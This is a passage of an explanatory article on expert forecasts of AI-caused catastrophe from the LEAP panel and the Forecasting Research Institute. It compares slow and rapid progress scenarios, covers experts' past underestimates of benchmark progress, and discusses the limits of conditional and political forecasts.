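| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
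| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If progress is rapid, the median expert expects a 15 per cent chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and attributes about two-thirds of that risk to AI. If progress is slow, AI's share is about 30 per cent. The reader of the MIT study asked for this kind of comparison, but LEAP's threshold for a catastrophe is far higher, at 800 million deaths rather than one million. This difference helps explain why the MIT figures for 2030 are so much higher. LEAP's question also leaves out a permanent loss of control in which most people survive.

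The Forecasting Research Institute says that moving from the slow world to the rapid one implies a fivefold increase in risk. This is true of the forecasts for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold, from 0.08 to 1 per cent. The forecasts don't show that rapid progress *causes* the whole increase. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes this limitation as a known flaw in conditional forecasts. A world with rapid progress might also have an arms race and weak regulation, which could raise the risk by themselves. An expert asked to imagine that world may include their effects in the estimate.

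Combining the two rows into one risk estimate would also require knowing how likely each scenario is, and the 23 and 28 per cent from the first survey are vote shares. The medians also don't show how much experts disagree. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that across the early surveys, about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

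The panel's tenth survey, from June and July, was about benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected American life expectancy to reach 95 years by 2100 if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. Neither survey gives a full picture of the experts' views, because a panel can expect rapid AI progress to lengthen most lives and still give it a one-in-ten chance of killing hundreds of millions of people.

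### How good are experts at forecasting AI?

LEAP's experts have recently underestimated how fast AI would improve. At the end of 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks.

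One reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved only 5 of 15 problems and earlier models had together solved 3, though none of them had solved more than one. The jump was therefore less dramatic than the percentages suggest, but the forecast was still wrong by about five years.

Something similar happened in spring 2026, when the panel predicted the longest software task that any model would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, up from 1.5 when the survey began. METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

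The experts have raised their expectations slightly since 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them twice, nine months apart, how important AI will be by 2040. On its scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The average forecast of experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

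Does this mean that experts underestimate the risk as well? It probably means their estimates are somewhat too low if they depend on slow progress, but the correction may be smaller than it sounds. Take an expert whose forecasts for 2100 match the table, with a 2 per cent risk if progress is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid, and ignore the scenarios in between. With a 20 per cent chance of rapid progress, the total risk is

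0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 per cent.

If the expert then realises that the probability of rapid progress is 60 per cent, three times the original figure, the estimated risk rises to 6.8 per cent. Correcting a very large error about AI progress therefore less than doubles the estimate. The estimate still depends mostly on how dangerous the expert thinks a world with powerful AI would be, which benchmark forecasts can't test.

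The outcome also depends on how people react. Some of the LEAP forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity, and others doubted it. Experts may be worse at predicting such reactions than at predicting technical progress. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people known for good AI forecasts earned their reputation on technical questions. The main example is Daniel Kokotajlo's essay "What 2026 Looks Like", in which the technical predictions mostly held up but the predictions about politics and culture mostly didn't. One essay is a small sample, but Morgan would also expect experts to struggle with politics and culture.

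Political forecasts can also be hard to score. LEAP's median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count because the models had already been released, so someone who had predicted early government action got no credit for being broadly right.

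AI systems might eventually do better than the panel. Astral Codex Ten reports that specialised AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. But about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse when FRI tested them on conditional questions. Like people, they also have no past human extinctions to learn from.

Forecasts of smaller disasters can partly test how well experts judge danger from AI. The median LEAP expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 25 per cent chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031. Together these imply a chance of about 16 per cent by 2031. A single event by then wouldn't show that this estimate was too low, because events with a 16 per cent chance sometimes happen. FRI would need dozens of such questions, on accidents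 and on how governments respond to them, to tell which experts judge danger well and whether those experts give higher or lower estimates for the larger catastrophes, where forecasts can't be checked.
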